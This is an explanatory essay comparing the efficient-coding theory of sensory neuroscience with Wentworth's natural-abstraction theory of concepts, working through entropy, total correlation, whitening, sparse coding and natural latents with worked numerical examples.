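# Redundancy in perception and in concepts: efficient coding and natural abstraction compared

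## What do "redundancy" and "shared information" mean?

Efficient coding is a neuroscience theory of why the early stages of sight, hearing and touch transform their signals as they do. It dates from the 1950s, when the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow took up the then new mathematics of communication. In Barlow's 1961 version, reviewed in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001), early sensory neurons serve to remove statistical redundancy from their input. Natural abstraction is a much younger theory, from research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Its main author, John Wentworth, argues that a concept such as "pencil" captures redundant information, meaning information that is repeated in many places in the world.

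How serious the conflict is depends on what "redundancy" refers to in each theory, and people use the word for several different quantities.

### Entropy and the letters of English

Both theories take their vocabulary from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome for somebody who knows the probabilities but has not yet seen the result. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

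H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. For a letter drawn from an alphabet of 26, the entropy is greatest when all the letters are equally likely, and it is then log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits.

English letters are not equally likely, and they depend on their neighbours: H often follows T, and U nearly always follows Q. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon worked out what these regularities cost. Taking letter frequencies into account brings the entropy down from 4.70 to 4.14 bits. For a reader who also knows the previous letter, it is 3.56 bits. The last drop, 0.58 bits, is the *mutual information* between adjacent letters, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

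I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known, and H(X,Y) is the joint entropy. Mutual information is symmetric, so a letter carries as much information about the one before it as about the one after. Shannon tested this by having a person guess the letters of a text backwards. The subject found this much harder than guessing forwards but did almost as well, getting 66 of 101 letters right on the first guess, compared with 70 going forwards.

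Shannon's redundancy is the gap between the most information that a set of signals could carry and what it does carry. He usually gave it as a fraction of the maximum. Counting regularities that stretch over about eight letters, he put the entropy of English at roughly 2.3 bits per letter, which makes the redundancy about 50 per cent. No table of frequencies could take him much further than that, so for longer stretches he used people. A subject guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each mistake, and in one passage of 129 letters got 69 per cent right. From experiments of this kind, with up to 100 preceding letters known, Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries something like one bit per letter and is roughly 75 per cent redundant. (Exactly one bit would make it nearer 80 per cent, the figure that later authors often quote.)

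The guessing game also shows that a code can remove redundancy without losing information. Suppose we replace every letter the subject guessed correctly with a dash and keep the rest. A perfect twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the whole text from the result. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, complained that people often confuse redundancy reduction, which in the strict sense is reversible, with throwing away the parts of a message that don't matter. Sensory systems do both, but throwing parts away needs a different justification.

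Large language models can now be used to play Shannon's game at scale, because they assign a probability to each next piece of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 short stories and got an entropy estimate consistent with about one bit per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found values within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context. On web text, their estimate kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. These models can only overestimate the entropy, so the redundancy they reveal is a minimum.

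So the redundancy of English depends on how much context the reader uses and how much the reader knows. Barlow made the same observation about animals. A regularity in the environment makes a signal redundant only for a receiver that has already learned the regularity.

### Total correlation, and what is shared

Mutual information deals with two variables. For larger sets the usual measure of dependence is *total correlation*, the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

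TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Total correlation (TC) is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and for two variables it equals their mutual information. Two fair coins tossed separately have one bit each and two bits jointly, so TC = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the coins are welded together so that they always land the same way up, the joint entropy falls to one bit, so TC = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In an example from Wentworth's essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, one variable is a coin toss and the other is a written record of it. If the record is wrong one time in ten, the total correlation is about 0.53 bits.

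Shannon's redundancy has two components, one from elements that take some values more often than others and one from dependence between elements. Total correlation measures only the second. For example, two independent coins that each land heads nine times in ten have a total correlation of zero, yet together they carry 0.94 bits out of a possible 2, because heads is much more likely than tails. The English figures include both components. Two adjacent letters could carry 9.40 bits but carry only 7.70. Unequal letter frequencies account for 1.12 of the missing 1.70 bits, and dependence between the letters accounts for the other 0.58.

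*Shared information* is narrower still. It means information that can be recovered from more than one part of a system, as opposed to *private detail*, which is found in only one part. Total correlation is an adequate measure of how much is shared between two coins, but in larger systems it can be very different from the amount shared. If a hundred clerks each record the result of one coin toss without error, the coin and the records have a total correlation of 100 bits, but they share only one bit, heads or tails. Each clerk's handwriting would be private detail. Total correlation can also be positive when nothing is shared. Suppose two coins are tossed and a third is then placed so that the number of heads is even. The total correlation of the three is one bit, but they share no information, because no coin on its own gives any clue to either of the others.

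### Three places where redundancy can lie

Redundancy can exist between parts of the world, or between parts of the sensory input that the world produces, whether or not a brain is there to exploit it. Neighbouring points in a photograph, for example, tend to be about equally bright. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in images with sixteen grey levels. Each pixel could carry four bits, but Kersten estimated from the proportion of correct guesses that it carried about 1.4. Wentworth's example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a gear spinning in a gearbox. The motion of one small patch of metal is enough to work out the speed of the whole gear, and from that the average motion of every other patch.

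Redundancy can also lie between the elements of a code, such as the neurons that respond to an image or the units of an artificial network. These elements are redundant if the activity of some helps to predict the activity of others, across the inputs that the system normally receives. If no element or combination of elements helps to predict another, the total correlation of the code is zero and the code is *factorial*, meaning that the probability of any joint pattern of activity is the product of the separate probabilities. Simoncelli and Olshausen derive this as a requirement of efficient coding, reasoning that it is wasteful for several neurons to carry the same information.

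Then there is redundancy between neurons with respect to one particular stimulus or task variable, which goes by the name of *population redundancy* in what follows. An experimenter picks a variable S, say the direction in which a pattern moves, and asks how far two neurons' responses R₁ and R₂ overlap in what they carry about S:

I(R₁;S) + I(R₂;S) − I(R₁,R₂;S).

A positive value means that the pair carries less information about S than the sum of the two separate contributions, so some of that information is duplicated. A negative value means that the pair carries more, which neuroscientists call synergy. The three coins above are an extreme case of synergy, since the first two separately carry no information about the third but together determine it completely. For larger groups, a common test is to record from more and more cells and measure how the information grows. *Efficient population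 coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, for example, treats information that grows more slowly than the number of cells as the sign of redundancy.

It is easy to slide from dependence between neurons to population redundancy, and a good deal of confusion comes from doing so. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003), in *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes*, warn that there is no single notion of independence for neurons, and they separate three. Activity independence means that the responses are independent over all stimuli taken together. Conditional independence means that they are independent while the stimulus stays fixed, so that the neurons share no noise. With information independence, what the neurons carry about the stimulus simply adds up. The expression for population redundancy can be rearranged to show how these hang together:

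I(R₁;S) + I(R₂;S) − I(R₁,R₂;S) = I(R₁;R₂) − I(R₁;R₂|S).

The right-hand side is the dependence between the two responses minus the dependence that remains once S is known. By this measure, two neurons with independent responses can therefore never be redundant about anything. But two neurons can depend on each other strongly and still not be redundant about the variable the experimenter chose. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* draws the same distinction for larger-scale brain recordings, separating redundancy about a controlled stimulus from the more general dependence that others measure between regions of a resting brain.

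The three kinds of redundancy can differ widely within one example. In an apartment building, forty flats share a boiler that works on half of all mornings. Each flat has a thermometer that reads either warm or cold, and the forty thermometers always agree. Their total correlation is 40 − 1 = 39 bits, so redundancy in the input is very high. Each morning the caretaker logs whether the boiler is running and whether the post has come. The post is also an even chance and is independent of the boiler, so the log has no redundancy between its elements. If a deputy starts to record the state of the boiler as well, the two boiler entries have a total correlation of one bit, and their redundancy about the boiler is also one bit. Their redundancy about the post is zero, since neither carries any information about it. The total correlation of the thermometers is still 39 bits.

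### Latent variables and concepts

Somebody who saw only the forty thermometers would soon suspect that something was making them agree. For that person, the boiler would be a *latent variable*, which people don't observe directly but posit to explain the variables they do observe. Barlow points to a long tradition of this in statistics. Psychologists have used factor analysis to explain scores on many intelligence tests by a few underlying factors, and analysts of social surveys posit "attitudes" behind the answers. Fitting the data well does not make a latent variable real, as the long arguments over intelligence testing show, but the variable can still describe the data very compactly.

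*Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives a cleaner example, in which many people measure the same stick, each with some random error. The measurements are correlated because a longer stick gives higher readings for everyone. Once the true length is known, only the independent errors remain, so the total correlation drops to zero. The length also works as a summary of the readings. Anyone who averages enough of them can estimate the length closely and use it to predict the next person's reading.

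Text is a less clear-cut example. Scheibner and colleagues measured small but real mutual information between characters thousands of places apart. One possible explanation is a latent variable shared by the whole document, something like its subject, which a reader infers more precisely as the text goes on. But they point out that for some kinds of text the entropy never levels off within the range they could test, so the uncertainty left after fixing the latent variable would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character. The alternative is that distant characters depend on each other directly, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

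Natural-abstraction theory focuses on *natural latents*, which are latent variables that (roughly) account for all the dependence between the parts of a system and can be inferred from any one of those parts.

In this debate, "concept" means a summary that a mind reuses across many situations. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in some chunk of the world that is relevant "far away", and he conjectures that most human concepts work like this. Someone who has taken apart almost any pencil knows what to expect inside the next. The speed of the gear also counts as a concept in this sense, although in ordinary speech it is a quantity. Information about the gear's speed is repeated across many patches of one object, whereas information about what pencils are like is repeated across many objects.

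*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, distinguishes two hypotheses. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is one mathematical account of what those abstractions are, and it could be wrong even if the first hypothesis is right. Neither requires each concept to have a word or a single neuron that represents it.

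## Why did efficient-coding theory hold that the senses remove redundancy?

### Predictable pictures and limited nerves

The theory started from the observation that most of what reaches the eye is predictable. Attneave (1954) demonstrated this in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* by playing Shannon's guessing game with a picture instead of a text. The picture, divided into 50 rows of 80 cells, showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall. Six subjects went through the cells in order, guessing the colour of each one until they got it right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 mistakes, but the subjects each made between 13 and 26. From this Attneave estimated that the picture contained at most 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5 per cent redundant.

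The mistakes came mainly at the edges of objects, especially where an edge changed direction. Attneave concluded that the information in a picture is concentrated at these places. To illustrate this, he marked 38 points where the outline of a sleeping cat curved most sharply and joined them with straight lines. The resulting drawing is still recognisably a cat.

Photographs of natural scenes are also highly redundant, though less obviously so than a picture in three flat colours. In *Natural Images*, Graham and Field (2009) estimate that a patch of eight by eight pixels has about 40 per cent of the entropy of random noise, and the proportion is lower for larger patches.

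The other half of the argument is that the nervous system has limited capacity. Attneave used an estimate of four million cones, the receptors for daylight vision. If each cone either fires or doesn't, the retina has 2 to the power of 4,000,000 possible states, and no brain could hold a separate neuron for each. In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) described the problem as a bottleneck. He cited old estimates that the receptors collect more than five million bits a second, while studies of reading and visual perception suggested that people can take in only 40 to 50.

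An animal could cope with a bottleneck by discarding most of the signal, so the bottleneck alone doesn't show that the senses should remove redundancy. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) suggested that sensory relays might detect a few "passwords" and reject everything else. Frogs, for example, snap at small moving objects, and some cells in the frog's retina respond vigorously to such objects. But he gave most of his paper to another hypothesis, that the relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. He compared this to a morning paper that doesn't mention that the sun set last night. Readers can still assume that it did, because they know that papers leave out such events.

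### A code that can be undone

Barlow used Shannon's measure of redundancy, the unused fraction of a channel's capacity. For a bundle of nerve fibres he gave the capacity as

C = −FR [(I/R) log (I/R) + (1 − I/R) log (1 − I/R)],

where F is the number of fibres, R is the number of moments per second at which a fibre could fire, and I is the average number of impulses per second that it does fire. Barlow treated only I as adjustable. Fibres normally fire in fewer than half of the available moments, and in that range a lower firing rate means a lower capacity. So if a relay passes on the same information with fewer impulses, it has reduced the redundancy. The way to do this is to give the commonest messages the fewest impulses.

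His example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two, X and Y, leaving it. There are four possible inputs at any moment and four possible outputs, which can be paired off in 24 ways. Every one of the 24 codes is reversible. Barlow's rule is to pair the commonest input with silence and the rarest with impulses in both output fibres. Suppose that B seldom fires without A, and that the frequencies are these:

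| Input | Frequency | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 10% | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 9% | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.29 to 0.21, and by Barlow's measure the redundancy falls from about 19 per cent to almost nothing. The joint entropy stays at 0.97 bits, because A and B can be recovered from X and Y, but the total correlation between the two fibres drops from 0.20 bits to almost zero. Y copies B, while X fires when A and B differ, a relation that neither input fibre signals on its own. Barlow expected real sensory neurons to behave like X, responding to features of the input that look odd or complicated in physical terms.

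Barlow assumed that nerves have no noise, though he admitted this was unrealistic. He also allowed that a real relay might lose some information, but he regarded any such loss as incidental. Attneave accepted the loss of information more readily. One of his figures is a field of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random, and he observed that if it were the upholstery of a sofa, any other random pattern would do as well. Swapping one pattern for another loses all 19,600 bits, but the loss doesn't matter to the viewer. This is a good point about perception, but the case for redundancy reduction doesn't depend on it.

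Barlow's reasons went beyond saving impulses. In a code like his, the number of impulses indicates how unusual the present situation is, and he thought this would help an animal to learn. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the clue to the right turning among patterns that also occur roughly once a day, which rules out most of what it senses. He conceded that the code would get in the way of some other jobs. Control of the pupil, for instance, seems to require the average level of light, which is just the sort of thing that the code tends to subtract. (When Barlow returned to the subject in 2001, he thought that he and Attneave had made too much of compression.)

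### Making equal use of every response

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, provided quantitative support for the theory by studying cells in the fly's eye that receive signals from photoreceptors and respond to contrast. Contrast here means the difference between the light at a point and the average light around it, divided by that average. Such a cell has a limited range of distinguishable responses. If it is too sensitive, many different strong contrasts will produce the same maximum response, and if it isn't sensitive enough, part of its range will go unused.

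When noise is negligible, the cell carries the most information if it uses all its response levels equally often. Atick sets out how the best response curve follows from this. Let P(c) be the probability density of a contrast c in the fly's surroundings and o the response to it. Contrasts in a small interval dc produce responses in a small interval do, so the two intervals have the same probability:

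P(o) do = P(c) dc.

Equal use means that P(o) is the constant 1/o_max, where o_max is the strongest response. Integrating from the lowest possible contrast, −1, then gives

o(c) = o_max ∫ P(c′) dc′, from −1 to c.

The response to a contrast c should be proportional to the share of natural contrasts lower than c. A contrast higher than 70 per cent of those the fly meets should get 70 per cent of the maximum response. The curve is therefore steepest around the most common contrasts, where small differences come up most often.

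Laughlin measured the contrasts in scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and recorded how the cells responded to sudden brightening and dimming. The responses lay close to the predicted curve. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* points out that this is remarkable because the prediction has no free parameters and comes entirely from the scenes.

But equal use removes only one component of Shannon's redundancy. Stretching each cell's responses in this way doesn't change the dependence between cells. If two neighbouring cells had a total correlation of one bit before, they still have one bit afterwards.

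### Subtracting what the neighbours predict

Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) dealt with the dependence. A cell can exploit the similarity of neighbouring points by subtracting the brightness that its neighbours predict and transmitting only the remainder. *Principles of perceptual representation* writes this as

x_d = s_d − Σ w_n s_n + ε,

where s_d is the light at position d, the s_n are the readings of the neighbours, the w_n are weights and ε is noise. Take a row of receptors, ignore the noise, and let each of two neighbours have a weight of one half. On an evenly lit wall where every receptor reads 100, the prediction is 100 and the output is zero. At a border between 100 and 60, the last receptor on the bright side has neighbours that read 100 and 60. The prediction is 80 and the output is +20. Just across the border the output is −20. So the cells respond at the edges, which is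 where Attneave's subjects made their mistakes.

If the weights add up to exactly one, every evenly lit wall gives an output of zero, so the overall brightness is lost. Weights that add up to slightly less keep a trace of it, so the row of inputs can be recovered from the row of outputs.

Srinivasan and his colleagues measured how correlation falls with distance in natural scenes and calculated how much inhibition from neighbouring cells would cancel that correlation. They compared the result with the inhibition found in the fly's eye. Simoncelli and Olshausen call the agreement "surprisingly good" and count it as the first quantitative evidence of decorrelation in early vision.

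Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich developed the same idea for the mammalian retina in terms of *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles in a given stretch of an image. Broad patches of light and shade have low spatial frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. In natural images the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. An image dominated by low frequencies changes slowly from point to point, so neighbouring points are correlated. If the power were the same at every frequency, as in white noise, different points would be uncorrelated. Recoding the image to equalize its power across frequencies is therefore a form of *whitening*.

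Atick derives the filter by minimising a cost that weighs redundancy against lost information. For a filter that multiplies frequency f by K(f), and images with power R(f), the cost is

E = ∫ |K(f)|² R(f) df − ρ ∫ log |K(f)|² df.

The first term is the total power of the output. Minimizing it alone would give a filter that transmits nothing. The second term prevents this because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as K(f) approaches zero, so the penalty for removing any frequency is unlimited. The constant ρ sets the weight of that penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to |K(f)|² to zero gives |K(f)|² = ρ/R(f). With R(f) proportional to 1/f², |K(f)| is proportional to f, so the filter should boost high frequencies more than low ones.

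In bright light, the sensitivity of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, does rise with spatial frequency over the lower part of the range. In spatial terms, this filter has the layout of a ganglion cell's *receptive field*, the region of the retina from which the cell takes its input. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surround inhibits it, or the other way round.

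Graham and Field are more cautious. They note that a rising sensitivity curve leaves neighbouring cells uncorrelated only if the cells are suitably spaced, and that the evidence indicates neighbours remain significantly correlated when an animal looks at natural scenes.

### What noise changes

The sensitivity of real ganglion cells falls again at the highest frequencies, and most of the rise disappears in dim light. Noise explains both effects. When few photons arrive, their number varies a good deal by chance, and the receptors add more noise.

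Suppose that two neighbouring receptors each produce a signal with a variance of 1, and that the correlation between the signals is 0.9. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Nearly all the variation is in the sum because the signals usually rise and fall together. Whitening divides each of these by its standard deviation, so the sum is multiplied by 0.73 and the difference by 3.16. The scaled sum and difference can then be turned back into two outputs, one for each receptor. These outputs are uncorrelated, and each equals 1.94 times its own receptor's signal minus 1.22 times the neighbour's.

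In dimmer light, each receptor might also have independent noise with a variance of 1, which adds 1 to the variance of both the sum and the difference. The sum still has more signal than noise, 1.9 to 1. In the difference, the noise variance is ten times the signal variance, so multiplying the difference by 3.16 would mostly amplify noise.

According to Simoncelli and Olshausen, Atick and Redlich showed that the physiology fits the whitening filter multiplied by the Wiener filter, the best linear filter for removing noise. The Wiener filter multiplies each component by the signal's share of the total variance, here 1.9/2.9 for the sum and 0.1/1.1 for the difference. The combined multipliers are then 0.48 and 0.29, so the difference no longer gets the larger one. Each output becomes 0.38 times its own receptor's reading plus 0.09 times the neighbour's, so averaging has replaced inhibition.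 The correlation between the two outputs is about 0.76, higher than the 0.45 between the two noisy input readings.

So efficient coding itself implies that the senses should keep redundancy when the input is noisy. Two unreliable readings of nearly the same brightness are more informative together than one alone, and the signal can be told apart from the noise only because it repeats across readings while the noise does not.

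Recordings from cats and macaques that Atick reproduces support this. In bright light, sensitivity peaks at intermediate spatial frequencies. As the light drops by successive factors of ten, the response to low frequencies comes to dominate, as expected if the retina is averaging over larger areas. The timing of the fly's responses changes in a similar way. *Principles of perceptual representation* cites van Hateren (1992), who found that the fly's responses to flashes are slower and more prolonged against a dim background.

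### A test with natural films

Most of this evidence comes from comparing a calculated filter with responses to artificial stimuli, so it doesn't show whether neurons produce a whitened output when an animal looks at natural scenes. Dan, Atick and Reid (1996) tested this in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

Dong and Atick (1995) made the prediction after measuring the power of natural images over time as well as space, using two- to four-second clips from commercial films and their own videos. From these measurements they calculated the filter that would remove correlations from one moment to the next.

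Dan and his colleagues recorded the activity of cells in this nucleus while anaesthetised cats watched natural films and films of white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. Simoncelli and Olshausen report that the power of the cells' output was fairly flat across temporal frequencies with natural films, but rose linearly with frequency with white noise. The cells therefore whiten only input with the correlations of natural scenes, rather than producing a flat output whatever they receive.

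A flat temporal spectrum is good evidence only that a cell's activity at one moment is uncorrelated with its own activity at other moments. It doesn't show whether different cells are uncorrelated with each other, which has to be tested by recording from them simultaneously.

### Sparse coding and independent components

Whitening removes correlations between pairs of points, but natural images also have a lot of other structure. Graham and Field cite an estimate that pairwise correlations account for only about 40 per cent of the redundancy in small patches. A whitened photograph still shows clear outlines of objects. Random noise with the same power spectrum as a photograph looks like clouds and contains no objects. Later stages of vision would have to deal with the remaining structure to get closer to a factorial code.

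Olshausen and Field (1996) approached this through *sparseness*, the property that only a few elements of a code are active at a time. They described each image patch I(x) as a sum of basic patterns φ_i(x), each multiplied by a coefficient a_i, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ_x [I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch, so it is large for a code that loses much information. In the second, S is a penalty that grows as a coefficient moves away from zero, such as its absolute value, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The procedure alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch, with the patterns held fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the sum of both terms over many patches.

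Olshausen and Field started with random patterns and trained them on hundreds of thousands of patches from natural scenes. The patterns became localised edges and stripes at various orientations and scales, although the training objective did not specify edges. These patterns strongly resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge or bar at one place and orientation.

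Searching for sparse coefficients is a way of searching for independent ones. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has a low entropy for its variance, so sparseness tends to lower the sum of the coefficients' separate entropies. If the recoding leaves the joint entropy unchanged, any drop in that sum lowers the total correlation by the same amount.

*Independent component analysis* searches for them more directly. Suppose each of two sensors picks up a mixture of two independent sources. Whitening makes the sensor readings uncorrelated, but it doesn't recover the sources, since any rotation of whitened data is equally uncorrelated. Independent component analysis picks the rotation in which the components are furthest from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because mixtures of independent sources tend to be more Gaussian than the sources themselves. Bell and Sejnowski (1997)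 and others applied it to natural images and obtained patterns like those of Olshausen and Field. Van Hateren and Ruderman (1998) applied it to blocks of film, each 12 by 12 pixels and 12 frames long, and got moving edges that resemble the receptive fields of direction-selective cortical cells.

Neither method achieves a factorial code. Both treat an image as a sum of components, but objects in a scene hide one another, so their images don't sum. Simoncelli and Olshausen show that when one edge filter responds strongly, the response of a nearby filter varies more widely, even though the two responses are uncorrelated. No further linear transformation can remove that dependence, but dividing each response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses removes much of it. Models that use this division account for several ways in which cortical neurons suppress one another.

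The likeness to the visual cortex, though impressive, doesn't prove that the cortex uses an efficient code. Graham and Field note that models fitted to neurons in the primary visual cortex typically predict less than half of the variance in the neurons' responses to new natural scenes. Nobody can say how efficiently these neurons represent an image without a better account of how they do it.

As Atick explains, a factorial code, which makes the elements independent without losing information, doesn't in itself reduce Shannon's redundancy. It moves the redundancy from dependence between elements to unequal use of each element's states. In the two-fibre example, the fibres can each be on or off, so together they could carry at most 2 bits, but they carry 0.97. Before the recoding, unequal use accounted for 0.83 bits of the shortfall and dependence for 0.20. Afterwards, unequal use accounted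 for all 1.03. The recoding counts as more economical only if the measure penalizes impulses, as Barlow's did, or if a second step fits the signals into a smaller range.

The most efficient distribution of a neuron's responses therefore depends on what is limited. If its maximum response is limited, it should use all response levels equally often, as Laughlin's cells do. If its average firing rate is limited, the best distribution is exponential, with weak responses common and strong ones rare. Baddeley and colleagues (1998), whose results Simoncelli and Olshausen review, found exponential distributions in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys viewing natural scenes.

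## Why does natural-abstraction theory look for concepts in repeated information?

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth argues that "pencil" and the speed of a gear are both good concepts because people can learn what pencils are like, or how fast the gear is turning, in many places and use that knowledge to make predictions in many others. People can learn about the tooth marks on a particular pencil only from that pencil, and the knowledge doesn't help them predict anything elsewhere.

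Wentworth says he first studied which information about a thing matters far away from it, and noticed afterwards that such information had to be repeated. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the role of distance with a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each of the cat's hairs has no effect that the mouse could predict, because noise soon washes it out, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal.

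Wentworth links distance to repetition with an argument he calls the Telephone Theorem. If nested layers of metal surround one patch of the gear, information about the patch can reach an outer layer only through all the layers inside it. Mutual information with the patch can't rise from one layer to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Where it has levelled off, each layer passes on all the information about the patch that it received. In the limit, this is possible only if the same quantity can be computed from each layer alone. Information that travels far is therefore repeated in every layer along the way.

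Wentworth proposed a procedure called resampling to define redundant information without first choosing what counts as far away. Applied to a set of human genomes, resampling discards one and draws a replacement using the probabilities that the remaining genomes imply. The replacement matches the others wherever they all agree, and if a tenth of them carry some mutation, it has about a 10 per cent chance of carrying it too. The procedure repeats many times, with a different genome each time, and the redundant information is whatever survives about the original set. With a coin toss and an accurate written record, the result survives indefinitely because each can be recovered from the other, but if the record is wrong one time in ten, almost nothing is left after a hundred rounds. In any finite set of noisy variables, all information about the original values is eventually lost, so the theory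 needs infinitely many variables, and the answer can then depend on the order in which one takes the limits. Wentworth said he was aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors. He later told Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote *Natural Abstractions* in 2023, that the proof sketch of his first resampling theorem was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be wrong.

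### The two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do without both the resampling and the infinite limits. They take some observable parts of the world, X₁ to Xₙ, and a latent variable Λ, and impose two conditions. The *mediation condition* is that the parts are independent given the latent variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Many rolls of a die of unknown bias satisfy this. Early rolls help to predict later ones only through what they indicate about the bias, so they are no help to anyone who knows the bias already. The *redundancy condition* is that each part, on its own, determines the latent variable:

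Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

Here the paper's example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can read off from any small patch of a picture of it.

Real systems seldom meet either condition perfectly, so both have an approximate form, with an allowance of ε bits. For mediation, the total correlation that remains between the parts, given Λ, may be at most ε. (Wentworth and Lorell write this as a divergence between two distributions, which comes to the same number.) For redundancy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after looking at any one part may be at most ε:

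H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

A natural latent has to meet both conditions, though either is easy to meet alone. A complete description of the system mediates between its parts, and a constant satisfies redundancy because it carries no information. The boiler in the apartment building is an exact natural latent over the forty thermometers, since any one thermometer reveals its state, and knowing that state reduces the total correlation from 39 bits to zero. Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an approximate case. Separate chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk does not help predict the motion in another.

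### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The paper's central theorem relates two latent variables, Λ and Λ′, which may be quite different. If Λ satisfies the mediation condition and Λ′ satisfies the redundancy condition over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two parts, X₁ and X₂. By mediation, they share information only through Λ. By redundancy, either part is enough to work out Λ′, so Λ′ is information they share, and it must have come through Λ. More precisely, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, and two independent quantities are always equal only if they are constant. So for any given value of Λ, Λ′ can take only one value.

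When the conditions hold only approximately, with errors ε_med and ε_red, the conclusion for two parts becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small input errors therefore lead to a small output error. The Telephone Theorem does not guarantee this, since it describes what happens in the limit.

Three results follow from the theorem. Suppose the boiler has three settings, off, low and high, and every thermometer shows which one it is on. The setting is a natural latent. First, it is the smallest mediator, because it meets the redundancy condition and so, by the theorem, every mediator determines it. The setting together with the date of the last service also mediates between the thermometers, for example, but includes more than it needs to. Second, the setting is the largest redundant latent variable, because it is itself a mediator and so determines everything that meets the redundancy condition.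 Whether the boiler is on or off also meets that condition, but it leaves out the difference between low and high. Third, a natural latent is unique in the sense that any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these results give a reason to expect different minds to arrive at the same concepts. A system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel would tend to settle on the smallest mediator. A system that has to reason reliably when any single input might fail would tend to track the largest redundant variable. If a natural latent exists, both systems would tend to arrive at it. This is a plausible intuition about what learning favours, but the theorems don't prove it.

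### Two batches of coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, so ε_med = 0. The median very nearly meets the redundancy condition, because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of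 one half. The chance of that is about 6 per cent, and the uncertainty in those cases is around one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

Neither variable is an exact natural latent. The median doesn't fully mediate between the two batches. If the first has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and you couldn't predict that from knowing only that heads were in the majority. The batches have nearly four bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for only about one of them. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

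### Translation between two minds

Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee about translation. Two people can agree in all their predictions and still have quite different things going on inside their heads, a problem Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In practice, people understand one another remarkably well. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. But this evidence doesn't establish when translation is guaranteed to succeed.

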